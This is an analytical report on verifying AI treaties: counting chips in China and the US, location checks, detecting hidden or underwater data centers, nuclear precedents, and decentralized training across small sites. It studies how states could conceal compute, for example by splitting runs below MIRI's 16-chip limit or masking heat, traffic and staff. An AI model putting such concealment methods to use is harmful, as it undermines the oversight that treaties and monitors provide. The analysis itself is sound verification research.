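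Comparing two countries' customs records reveals more. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At $40,000 per chip, the $3.2 billion gap would equal 80,000 chips. Such gaps can be innocent, since countries often disagree about the origin of goods that pass through a third port. But the method needs no informants, and smugglers who lie to one customs office may have no reason to lie to the other.

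The United States has unusual advantages here. It has legal power over the sellers, can prosecute their staff, and gets help from governments such as Singapore's. Yet the top of Epoch AI's interval is more than five times the bottom. Evidence also tends to come late, when investigators catch a repeat offender and reconstruct the earlier deals. This improves the estimate of how many chips China already has but gives no warning of a cluster being assembled now.

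### Checking where a chip is

A *location check* would replace the paper trail with a message from the chip. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key built into its hardware and sends it back. The signals can't travel faster than light, which covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber. If a server in Singapore gets the reply within two milliseconds of sending the number, the chip is within about 200 kilometers. The exchange would take at least 26 milliseconds with a chip in Shenzhen, 2,600 kilometers away.

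Smugglers can slow a chip's reply but not speed it up, so they can't easily make a distant chip look near. To cheat, they would have to extract the chip's key and leave it in Singapore while the chip went to China. A chip that never connects to the internet can't answer, which would be suspicious but would not reveal where the chip had gone.

US law requires a license to export the most advanced chips to China, and exporters must not sell to buyers they know will pass the chips on illegally. When the Chip Security Act was introduced in May 2025, no federal law required chips to report their location. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require location checks on advanced chips before export, and would require exporters to report any chips found in the wrong place. In 2026 a congressional committee was still urging Congress to pass it.

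In December 2025 Nvidia described software that lets data center operators monitor their chips, including where they are. Customers decide whether to install it, so it can help an honest cloud company find missing equipment but will do little against a smuggler.

Washington has meanwhile loosened some of its limits on sales. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* describes the Trump administration's plan, announced on 8 December 2025, to approve sales to China of Nvidia's H200, the most powerful AI chip it had ever approved for the country. Chips bought openly are easier to count than smuggled ones, so looser controls would make the balance more accurate but the total larger.

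Even a compulsory location check would cover only some of the chips that need counting. Washington could learn whether chips sold to Malaysia were still there, but it could not use the check to locate chips already sold without the feature or chips that Huawei makes. Beijing would gain nothing from an export rule, since American chips in American data centers are never exported. Chinese officials also regard such features as a threat. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged tracking functions and "backdoors" in the H20. Under a treaty such as MIRI's draft, both states would help locate chips on their own territory with their own police and reporting rules, a large advantage over what either could do from outside.

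### What China makes for itself

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, made 800,000 of them in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. The 2026 output is equivalent to about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of the compute that Nvidia is expected to ship. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast as an H100.

Nobody outside China has counted these chips. Epoch AI counted the memory that Huawei could obtain and worked out how many chips it would supply:

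| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Ordinary memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The total matches a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million. But the method works best for chips that use HBM, and half of the chips in the total don't. The 950PR probably uses memory related to the kind in phones, which the Chinese company CXMT already makes in large quantities, so memory limits its production much less. The HBM rows are also uncertain because Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before new export controls took effect in December 2024. Epoch AI thinks that was enough for one to two million Ascend chips, a range of a million chips in a single entry.

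The logic is no easier to count. A teardown of a 910C showed that TSMC had made its logic, despite the export controls, while Samsung or SK Hynix had made its memory. The newer chips depend much more on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. Without ASML's best machines, SMIC has to print each layer in several passes. Its most advanced process fits about half as many transistors into the same area as the TSMC process that Nvidia will use next. An analyst most needs to know SMIC's *yield*, the share of chips that come out working, but SMIC has no reason to publish it. Huawei shrank the pieces of logic in the 950 from 665 square millimeters to 400, probably because smaller pieces are less likely to contain a defect.

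The Chinese designers Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba are increasing production of their own chips, but Epoch AI's ownership data covers only Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon. In its comparison of AI computing capacity across countries, the Federal Reserve (2026) treats its Chinese figures as lower bounds because China's data is opaque, and leaves China out of its chart of planned clusters.

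Memory may make the count easier for a while. Epoch AI expects Huawei's stockpile of foreign HBM to run out in 2026. After that, Huawei's HBM will come mainly from CXMT, a smaller Chinese company called XMC, and smugglers, so a foreign intelligence service could learn a lot from a source inside CXMT or from images of its factories. On Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028. Undetected smuggling would make that estimate too low. In a scenario that Epoch AI calls implausible, with ten times as much smuggled as domestic HBM, the 2028 figure would be about 11 million. Stacks of memory are also easier to smuggle than servers because they are far smaller.

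### A balance for China

These estimates give a rough chip balance for China at the end of 2026:

| Entry | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Legal purchases and Huawei's chips, to the end of 2025 | 1,120,000 |
| Smuggled, to the end of 2025 | 660,000 |
| Huawei's output in 2026 | 880,000 |
| Less chips known to be scrapped | 0 |
| Less the Horinger and Ulanqab sites | −204,000 |
| **Unplaced** | **about 2,460,000** |

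Uncertainty about smuggling alone puts the remainder anywhere between 2.1 and 3.4 million. That range is 1.3 million wide, equal to thirteen clusters of 100,000, so only a very large project would show up as a discrepancy in this balance. The table also leaves out the smaller Chinese chip designers, smuggling in 2026 and any H200s that China has bought, all of which would raise the total.

The total is more reliable than the remainder because independent estimates roughly agree with it. The official figures that Trivium China relayed imply about 1.6 million H100s in May 2026, compared with 1.78 million in the table for the end of 2025, though the official figures probably use a different number format. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives about 2.8 million, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, including compute that Chinese companies rent from others. Epoch AI estimates from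 customs records that about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in China. The first two lines of the table add up to just under 9% of the 20.2 million.

The balance is therefore more useful for estimating the most computing power a rival could have than for finding what it hides. If China has 2.7 million H100-equivalents, its entire stock is less than twice that of Colossus 2. The US government could reasonably conclude that China can't secretly match the largest American campuses, because doing so would take a noticeable share of its companies' computing power. But it couldn't rule out a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips, which would take only about 4% of the total.

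### How China would count American chips

A Chinese analyst can begin with company accounts. Nvidia has to publish its revenue every quarter and comments on which chips it is selling. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's revenue from computing products was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, and $111.0 billion in the following three quarters. Dividing the second figure by an average price of $40,000 gives 2.8 million chips, and by $30,000 gives 3.7 million. Better price data would narrow this range, and Chinese intelligence can buy the same industry research as investors.

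Google's chips are harder to count because Google uses most of them itself. Outsiders estimate the number from the financial accounts of Broadcom, which helps make them. Epoch AI estimates that Google's stock of TPUs is equivalent to nearly 4 million H100s, but its interval runs from 3.1 to 4.5 million.

Information about the parts would help with both. TSMC, SK Hynix and Samsung are headquartered in Taiwan and South Korea, which are close to China and contain many targets for its intelligence services. The companies' delivery records would answer most questions about production. The American government can ask for many of these records or make its own companies hand theirs over, while China would probably have to steal them.

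China would still know the American total much more accurately than the United States knows China's. But the American stock is so much larger that more of it has no known location. Epoch AI's customs estimate puts 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 in the United States. Even if every site on Epoch's map were American, 26% of the world's compute would be in the United States but not on the map. With a world total of 20.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, that is more than 5 million, or about twice China's entire stock. Nearly all of it is surely in ordinary commercial data centers that nobody has mapped yet, but a Chinese analyst who assumes the worst can't prove this from the chip balance.

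Locating the rest of the chips would still not show who uses them, because the owner of a chip is often not its user. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. A secret US government project could do the same, and every chip it used would then be in a building that Beijing had already accounted for.

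## Searching for a single hidden data center

The owners of the sites on Epoch AI's map mostly didn't try to hide them, but a government that expects sabotage has a reason to hide its most important cluster. It may also have enough chips to fill a hidden site, since the rough balance for China leaves about 2.5 million H100-equivalents without a known location. Its rivals have to judge how well satellites, electricity records and informants work against an owner who knows about all three methods.

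### What concealment does to each method

Koopmanschap and Barten look for the *breaking point* of each detection method, the site size below which it stops working. They rate the methods for sites of 100,000, 10,000, 1,000 and 100 H100-equivalents, first assuming the owner hides nothing, then assuming the owner actively conceals the site.

| Method | What it requires | Nothing hidden | Active concealment |
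|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | No permission | Works at 10,000 and above | Works partly at 100,000, fails at 10,000 |
| Aircraft and drones | Access to the airspace | Works at 10,000 and above, partly at 1,000 | Works partly at 100,000, fails at 10,000 |
| Power records | The utility's cooperation | Works at 100,000, partly at 10,000 and 1,000 | Works partly at 100,000, fails at 10,000 |

The two authors conclude that a watcher can find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents, chiefly by satellite, if owners don't hide them. If owners do, nobody can rule out secret sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one of 100,000 would be difficult. A site at the upper end of that range is large enough for a training run twice the size of Grok 4's.

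These ratings are judgments based on thin evidence. The 10,000 figure rests on one study, Clymer's classifier test, which used buildings whose owners weren't hiding them. No experiment supports the concealment column, and Koopmanschap and Barten themselves describe concealment as under-investigated. They also give no breaking points for intercepted signals or for sensors that detect vibration and similar traces, because an owner can suppress both the signals and the traces. The true limit could be well below 10,000 for a good agency, or above 100,000 against a very careful state.

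A treaty would make the search much easier. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, they would have to look for hidden sites only once, when the treaty began, because no further chips could reach a secret building. Without a treaty, new chips arrive every month, so the search has to continue.

### Under water

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) is a detailed public study of whether a state could secretly train a frontier model in a data center on the sea floor. Such a center is a set of sealed steel capsules, cooled by cold seawater and connected to the shore by a cable for power and data. Small ones exist. Microsoft ran 864 servers, drawing 240 kilowatts, off Orkney in Scotland from 2018 to 2020, and formally ended the project in 2024. The Chinese company Highlander operates a commercial site about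 35 meters deep off Hainan.

An underwater cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be hundreds of times larger than Microsoft's underwater data center. It would draw about 150 MW, or up to 200 MW with denser hardware. At 2 MW per capsule, it would need 75 to 100 capsules on 1.7 to 9 hectares of seabed. No one has demonstrated that much power in a fully submerged capsule. Submarine cables already carry far more than 200 MW, and cooling is easier than on land.

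Maintenance is the main obstacle. Technicians in a large cluster constantly reseat plugs, clean optical fibers and replace broken parts. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. If faults grow in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 would stop about every half hour. Many repairs need a technician, and nobody can open a sealed capsule on the seabed. Microsoft's servers failed at an eighth of the usual rate, which the company put down partly to the dry nitrogen inside the capsule. Nitrogen doesn't prevent faults in the optical links, though, and Teague and colleagues consider these arguably the worst reliability problem. A state could install many spare links and machines instead of making repairs, but this would take a lot of money and time.

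Once such a cluster was running, a rival would have trouble seeing its heat. The warming of the water is roughly:

warming = heat released ÷ (heat capacity of water × current speed × width of the cluster × depth of mixing)

A cluster 300 meters wide that releases 150 MW of heat into a lake whose water moves at half a centimeter per second would warm the water by about 0.7°C if the heat mixed through all 35 meters of depth. In summer, a warm surface layer may limit the mixing to 10 meters, and the water would then warm by about 2.4°C. Surface temperatures vary naturally by 0.3 to 0.5°C even in the steadier ocean basins, so a satellite might detect the summer warming. Along most open coasts the water moves much faster, and the warming is too small to distinguish from natural variation. Satellite thermal cameras are also coarse. Each Landsat-8 pixel covers a hectare, so the cluster would fill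 between two and nine pixels. SatVu's HotSat-2 is far sharper, but it records an infrared band that isn't suited to measuring sea temperature.

Listening works slightly better. The cluster's transformers would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, and Teague and colleagues estimate that a sonobuoy, a floating buoy with an underwater microphone, could pick this up from 5 to 20 kilometers away. A country's territorial sea extends 22 kilometers from its coast, so a foreign navy would probably have to place its buoys within those waters. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same pitch, so the sound would not identify its source. An underwater drone with sonar could take a clear picture of the capsules, but an alert coast guard would probably notice the drone.

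The cluster is easiest to find during construction. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, and building the capsules takes similar skills, so satellites can watch a fairly short list of shipyards for unusual production. About 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle heavy power cables. These ships broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can spot one that has switched off its transmitter. Repairs would repeatedly bring ships back to the same patch of sea.

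Watching shipyards and cable ships works less well against China than the small numbers suggest. China builds many ships, and Highlander's underwater data center business gives Chinese yards an ordinary reason to make such capsules. Highlander's newer site near Shanghai, which is only partly submerged, gets its power from an offshore wind farm, so Chinese cable ships also have ordinary reasons to work near data centers. Teague and colleagues concede that a cable would not stand out if laying it looked like other commercial activity or happened before anyone was watching.

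The sea floor is also a strange place for a state to put a cluster if it fears sabotage. Explosions wrecked the Nord Stream gas pipelines in 2022, and investigators had great difficulty establishing who was responsible. An attacker who found an underwater cluster could hope to be just as hard to identify.

### Disguised buildings and tunnels

Teague and colleagues consider the underwater route much harder than building underground or disguising a data center as an ordinary industrial building. Technicians can walk into both kinds of site on land. At a disguised building, equipment arrives in normal shipments and people can come and go without raising suspicion. Once running, either kind might be easier for a rival to find than an underwater cluster, but they think the difficulty of hiding marine construction outweighs this. They studied the sea floor in detail and the alternatives only briefly,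 so the ranking is plausible but not well tested.

Disguising a data center as a factory does not change how much energy it uses. A site with 100,000 H100s needs 180 to 210 MW, and a real factory that draws that much power handles a matching quantity of goods. A 200 MW aluminum smelter, for example, makes about 125,000 tonnes of metal a year from about twice that weight of alumina, so trains or ships must serve it all year. If a supposed smelter has the expected substation but little freight traffic, an analyst has good reason to look closer.

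The comparison is much less useful at 10,000 H100s. Many ordinary factories draw 20 MW, and their freight is less distinctive. A state could also present the cluster as an ordinary data center, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats the difference in cooling equipment as fairly easy to hide. The watcher would then know the building's location and approximate power but be wrong about what was inside.

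Building a data center underground hides the building, but the digging is visible. At 2,000 square meters for every 10 MW, a 200 MW site would need about 40,000 square meters of floor space. Halls six meters high would mean removing 240,000 cubic meters of rock, before counting tunnels and cooling plant. That is about 650,000 tonnes, or more than 20,000 loads for a 30-tonne truck. Satellites can see the heaps of rock, the roads and the tunnel entrances. According to the MAIM paper, building underground also takes several times as long as building on the surface, which gives rival states more chances to notice.

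Rock conducts heat slowly, so pumps or fans must also bring nearly all of an underground data center's heat to the surface. Removing 200 MW with water that warms by 10°C would require pumping nearly five cubic meters every second. Analysts could use a thermal camera to look for a warm discharge of that size into a river or lake.

None of these signs is unique to AI. Mines produce heaps of rock, and armies dig tunnels for headquarters, missiles and ammunition. Analysts can probably detect a large excavation, but they often won't be able to tell what it is for.

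### The Beijing Military City

A construction site southwest of Beijing shows how easily speculation can fill that gap. In early 2025 the Financial Times published satellite images of a military complex of about 1,500 acres, roughly ten times the size of the Pentagon. According to Taiwan News, American officials believe that deep holes visible in the images will hold bunkers to protect China's leaders in a war. Renny Babiarz, a former analyst at the US agency that interprets satellite images, saw signs of several possible underground facilities connected by passages, but said a full assessment would need more information. Straight Arrow News' *China building military base 10x larger than the Pentagon* adds that about 100 cranes were working there, nearby hiking trails had closed, and signs forbid drones and photographs.

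In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Joe Webster proposes that the complex could conceal a huge data center campus. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council think tank and editor of the China-Russia Report newsletter, argues that the site has plenty of room and an excuse for heavy security, that a nearby lake could supply cooling water and partly mask the heat, and that one large campus trains models more efficiently than several distant ones. In his own preliminary, non-specialist review, he found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there.

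Webster's argument shows that a data center could fit on the site, which is very weak evidence that there is one. One would expect guards, tunnels and cranes at a wartime headquarters anyway, so seeing them does not make a data center more likely. He also misleadingly compares the site's 1,500 acres with about 92 acres for a campus that Meta is building in Louisiana. The 92 acres is the floor space of Meta's buildings, and the land around them covers more than 2,000 acres. He adds that a government committed to a secret AI program would try to conceal the evidence, which is true but applies equally to every other guarded site in China.

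Better evidence of a data center would be signs that a headquarters wouldn't produce. A bunker doesn't need hundreds of megawatts, so new high-voltage lines and a large substation would be significant. So would warm water flowing into the lake or a report of servers arriving by the truckload. At VNET's campus in Inner Mongolia, which isn't hidden, Epoch AI can track progress by checking which buildings have their chillers. Until someone reports comparable signs near Beijing, an intelligence service should check the site occasionally but not treat the possibility of a hidden data center there as a finding.

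### Natanz, Fordow and the Syrian reactor

Intelligence services have searched for secret buildings of this kind before. Three well-known cases are two Iranian plants for enriching uranium (raising the share of the isotope that reactors and bombs use) and a Syrian reactor of a type suited to making plutonium.

| Site | Work began | Exposed | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz, Iran | About 2000 or 2001 | August 2002 | An exiled opposition group |
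| Fordow, Iran | By 2006 or 2007, perhaps earlier | September 2009 | Several years of work by Western intelligence services |
| Al Kibar, Syria | About 2001 | Spring 2007 | Photographs from inside the building |

The National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile group, announced the existence of Natanz at a press conference in Washington. Months later, commercial satellite images showed large halls being built underground. Iran had not yet enriched any uranium there. American intelligence may already have known about the site, and some writers suspect that a foreign intelligence service gave the group its information.

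Iran built its Fordow enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom. American officials said in 2009 that they had followed the project for several years. Iran declared the plant to the IAEA that September, a few days before the American, British and French leaders made it public, presumably because it had learned that they knew about it. Iran told the agency that work had started in 2007, but satellite images showed earlier activity. Enrichment began more than two years after the announcement, so the discovery came in time.

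American officials told reporters in April 2008 that they had seen Syria's reactor building in satellite images but could not tell what it was. Its outer walls hid the shape of a reactor, and it had no cooling tower because it took its cooling water from the Euphrates. Photographs from inside, which Israeli agents had reportedly copied from a Syrian official's computer, showed that it was a reactor. By then it was nearly complete. Israel bombed it on 6 September 2007, about six years after construction began.

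These cases suggest that images can show where a building is and when work on it started, but its purpose may remain unclear until someone obtains inside information. They also show that such a search can take years even in a small country. National services do much of this work for the inspectors too. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than through its own efforts.

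The record of successes is also one-sided, since nobody can list the projects that stayed secret. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) gives two reasons to think there were few. A state that builds nuclear weapons to deter its enemies wants them to know about the weapons, and a new government may reveal its predecessor's secret program. Of the ten states that most experts think have acquired nuclear weapons, all but Israel and South Africa announced it promptly. The first reason is much weaker for AI. In a MAIM standoff, a state that reveals its project invites sabotage, so it has a strong reason to keep the project secret until it has won.

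Other differences make the AI search harder. Uranium and plutonium leave traces that inspectors can collect on a cloth, and the IAEA found processed uranium at the Syrian site months after the bombing. AI chips leave no such residue. Few countries have enrichment plants, so finding one is significant in itself, but thousands of innocent data centers exist. Iran and Syria also needed foreign suppliers, whose dealings intelligence services could follow. The United States still has this advantage with China, which relies on foreign chips and memory, but it will shrink as Chinese factories improve.

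The time a search takes matters most. The Iranian sites were years from producing enough material for a bomb when they became public. A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs less than five months to repeat Grok 4's training run, and builders have taken as little as a year to bring a 1,000 MW campus into operation. A search that took six years, as the Syrian one did, would find an AI project long after it had first succeeded. But the cluster would keep running and growing, so a rival that found it late would still have something to sabotage.

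### People who know about the project

Inside information settled the Syrian case, so the number of people who could provide it for a secret AI project matters. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counted the names in published contributor lists and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. Those lists probably leave out suppliers' staff and the people who build and maintain the data centers. Hiding a site underground or disguising it would likely cost more and involve more people who could talk.

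If each of *n* people independently has a probability *p* of leaking in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 0.5%, a staff of 287 has a 76% chance of a leak within a year, and a staff of 50 has a 22% chance. Real staff don't act independently, because a security service picks loyal people, watches them and may punish their families. The leak also has to reach the right foreign agency, which then has to believe it. The calculation is therefore more reliable for explaining why a state would keep its project small than for predicting any particular leak.

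Scher writes that an intelligence service without a tip could start with the people and organizations most likely to do restricted research, then watch them through agents, intercepted messages and financial records of hiring and chip rentals. He expects this to be harder than finding secret weapons programs, because data centers and chips are the only parts of AI research with a notable physical footprint, and the research needs relatively few chips. He also suggests sting operations, in which officers pose as recruiters for a secret project to see which researchers or chip owners accept. Police can do this at home, but a foreign officer who tried it in a rival state would risk prison.

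A halt in publishing can also be a sign of a secret project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. An analyst today could notice that a group of well-known AI researchers had stopped publishing, changed employers or moved to a remote city. But the leading AI companies already leave much of their research unpublished, so a halt in publishing is weaker evidence than it was in 1942.

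Informants can report what a cluster is for, which satellites cannot, but they are also the source a rival can most easily shut off. Scher proposes secure, anonymous channels for whistleblowers, which help someone who has already decided to speak but not someone under constant surveillance. The New York Times reported in 2017 that China had killed or imprisoned more than a dozen CIA sources over two years from 2010. Chinese services trying to recruit in the United States face a less repressive government, and far more of the relevant people there travel, change jobs and talk to journalists.

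AI may reduce the number of potential informants. As models take over more of the engineering, a secret project will need fewer researchers, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* predicts that this will weaken every method that depends on staff. It also predicts that people will still have to lead such projects and build and maintain the data centers. The electricians and technicians will know where the data center is, even if they know little about the model.

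## Keeping track of compute spread over small sites or rented abroad

A state that doubts it can hide a 200 MW building can instead divide the work among sites too small to attract attention, or rent chips in another country. Both options used to be impractical for training large models because the chips had to be close together, but that constraint is weakening.

### How to train with slow links

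In ordinary training, the chips exchange results after every step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates how long this would take over home internet connections. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts. A computer with an upload speed of 60 megabits per second would take about eight days to exchange one update. Training the model took about 235,000 updates, so the run would last about 5,000 years. Connections between servers in a modern data center are thousands of times faster.

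Most methods for slow links exchange less data, less often. The best known is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training, which Google DeepMind published in 2023. It works in rounds:

1. Each site gets a full copy of the model and its own share of the training data.
2. It trains its copy alone for a set number of steps, from a few dozen to several hundred.
3. It works out how far each parameter has moved since the start of the round.
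4. The sites exchange these changes and average them.
5. Each site applies the average to the model it had at the start of the round, then begins the next round from the result.

In its simplest form, the last step is:

new shared model = old shared model + α × average change

The number α sets how far the shared model moves. DiLoCo also carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds, which improves the result.

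If the sites synchronize every 30 steps, they exchange a thirtieth as much data as they would by synchronizing every step. They can also compress that data. In a variant called SparseLoCo, each site divides its changes into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest in each block. Each number sent takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block shrinks from 131,072 bits to 896, or about 146-fold. The site keeps what it didn't send and adds most of it to the next round's changes.

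The sites' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, and averaging many different copies gives a worse model. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If that trend continued, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a single site for the same result. Each site also needs enough memory for the whole model, unless the sites form groups in which each site holds a few layers and passes its intermediate results along, which takes more network traffic.

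### The largest runs so far

The table compares three decentralized runs with Grok 4. The figure for Consilience uses the standard estimate of six operations per parameter for each token (piece of text) in the training data.

| Run | Year | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Grok 4's compute as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | 2024 | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² | 8,000 |
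| Consilience (Nous Research) | 2025 | 40 billion | about 3 × 10²³ | 1,700 |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI) | 2026 | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1,000 |

The largest runs of 2026 are probably bigger than Grok 4's, so the real gap is wider.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run with about 20 participants, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, connected by links of 500 Mbps for downloads and 110 Mbps for uploads. They alternated 20 minutes of training with 70 seconds of synchronizing, so the chips were computing 94.5% of the time. For INTELLECT-1, a model a seventh of the size, the figure was 82%.

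The loss of quality is harder to measure. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on a widely used test of general knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which had almost twice as much training text. On a test of common sense, Covenant-72B scored 80.6% and Llama 2 70B scored 84.3%. The two models learned from different data, so these scores don't isolate the effect of slow links. *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes Covenant-72B as a model that people would have been happy to use in 2023 or 2024.

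In a cleaner comparison, Google researchers Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) trained the same models both in the ordinary way and across eight loosely connected groups of chips. Their paper, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, reports matching test scores at every size up to 9 billion parameters. Google DeepMind (2026) also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second (Gbps), roughly what existing internet connections between data centers can provide.

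The compute used in decentralized training runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, against fivefold for frontier runs. At those rates, decentralized runs would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that they will, mainly because volunteers and small companies can't gather enough chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project, reached a peak speed that would yield about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. A government doesn't face the same limit, because it can order its companies to contribute. Epoch AI thinks decentralized training is probably technically feasible at frontier scale, although many of the techniques haven't been tested together or on very large models.

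### A few large campuses

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) write in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that policy debates often confuse training across several clusters with training on hardware that a community contributes. For an intelligence service, the size of each site matters more than who contributes the chips.

Spread-out compute is easiest to watch when it sits on a handful of large campuses, because satellites can see each one. Microsoft and Google are already building such networks, and Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10,000 MW run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart. The likely mistake is to judge each campus separately. Horinger and Ulanqab together have about 204,000 H100-equivalents. If Beijing had their owners pool them, and the two sites lost about 14% to drift, as Epoch AI's trend implies, they could repeat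 Grok 4's training run in under three months.

Spreading a run over distant sites also makes it harder to sabotage. In the method that Douillard and colleagues tested, each group of chips works at its own pace and a central program merges whatever updates have arrived, so if one group stops, the others carry on. They simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year. With eight groups, the chips spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 58% for the ordinary method. The method was designed for breakdowns, but it would work much the same after an attack. A saboteur who knocked out one of eight equal sites would slow the run by about an eighth, whereas the MAIM argument assumes that a rival can disable the project.

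### A hundred sites of one megawatt

If 100,000 H100-equivalents were split across 100 sites of 1,000, each site would draw about 1 MW, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Their estimate is reasonable for recent hardware, since the IT power per site would be nearly 1.5 MW with actual H100s and about 0.85 MW with the chips in Colossus 2.

A site of this size is far too small for satellites to detect reliably, and its air-cooled chillers look like those of a hotel. About 3% of the some 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States have central chillers, so the 100 sites would be hidden among nearly 180,000 others, or about one site per 1,800 buildings. Electricity records help little with sites this small.

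Suppose a project spreads its chips evenly over 100 sites, and the watcher has an independent 2% chance of finding each one. The watcher has an 87% chance of finding at least one site, but on average finds only two. Those two hold 2% of the chips and look like two small data centers. Unless the watcher can link them to the other sites, it learns almost nothing about the project.

The rival pays for this in time. By Epoch AI's trend, 100 sites need about 2.5 times as much compute as one. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could repeat Grok 4's run in 145 days at a single site, so the dispersed version would take nearly a year. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, uses a simple formula for the longest run worth doing:

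maximum time = 1 ÷ (growth rate of chip efficiency + growth rate of algorithms + growth rate of budgets)

At recent growth rates this is about four and a half months, a stricter limit than the year or so estimated earlier. To finish in 145 days, the rival would need at least 250,000 chips instead of 100,000. That is more than 9% of the rough total for China, up from 4%, so dispersal makes a project easier to notice in a chip balance, though harder to find on the ground. The factor of 2.5 is uncertain because it extends a trend measured on far fewer sites.

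### Purchases, staff and network traffic

A dispersed project leaves more traces of other kinds. Rahman thinks investigators can easily detect purchases on this scale by private buyers in market economies. A government can buy through many agencies and keep the accounts secret, so the chip balance is more useful than bank records for monitoring a state.

More sites also need more people. Meta's fault records from training Llama 3 work out to one fault per 50,000 chip-hours, so a site with 1,000 chips would have a fault about every two days. If each site needs five people, 100 sites need 500. If each person has a 0.5% chance of leaking each year, as assumed earlier, the chance of at least one leak within a year is 92%, compared with 53% for a single building with a staff of 150.

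But people at small sites may know less. Technicians who repair servers in an anonymous hall may believe they work for a hospital or a cloud company, and they have no reason to know about the other 99 sites. Rahman rates the effectiveness of whistleblower programs as high against private evaders but low against states.

Training across dispersed sites creates network traffic that intelligence agencies could look for, because the sites must send updates over outside lines, whereas a cluster in one building keeps this traffic inside. The amount is small, however. Rahman calculates that sites with up to 16 H100-equivalents each could together pass 10²⁵ FLOP with less than 40 Mbps of traffic per site, which is below the 57 Mbps average upload speed of an American home connection. Encryption hides the content, and the operator can send the data at irregular times and through intermediaries. Sites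 with 1,000 chips would probably train larger models and send more, but a business connection could carry the traffic without looking unusual.

The servers through which sites exchange updates may reveal more than the traffic does. Covenant-72B's participants uploaded their updates to Cloudflare's online storage, and the others downloaded them from there. A government would use its own servers, but hackers who got into them could see which sites connect, giving them the list of sites that satellites can't provide.

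### MIRI's 16-chip limit

A treaty would address compute spread over small sites by regulating very small clusters. In MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the 16-H100 limit on unmonitored clusters also applies to chips networked to work together, however small each group is. Inspectors who found one group of 16 would have trouble proving that it was linked to others, because its owner could deny that it belonged to anything larger.

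MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), a post from April that also appeared on the forum LessWrong, describes this as a loophole and proposes a fix. Rahman's paper followed in May with the full calculations. He simulated an evader who keeps every site at or below 16 H100-equivalents, connects them at 100 Mbps and trains for up to two years:

| Training compute reached (FLOP) | Sites | Cost of hardware | One-site run that gives a model of equal quality (FLOP) |
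|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 2.1 × 10²⁵ (GPT-4) | 101 | $91 million | 7.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ (Llama 3.1 405B) | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁶ | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

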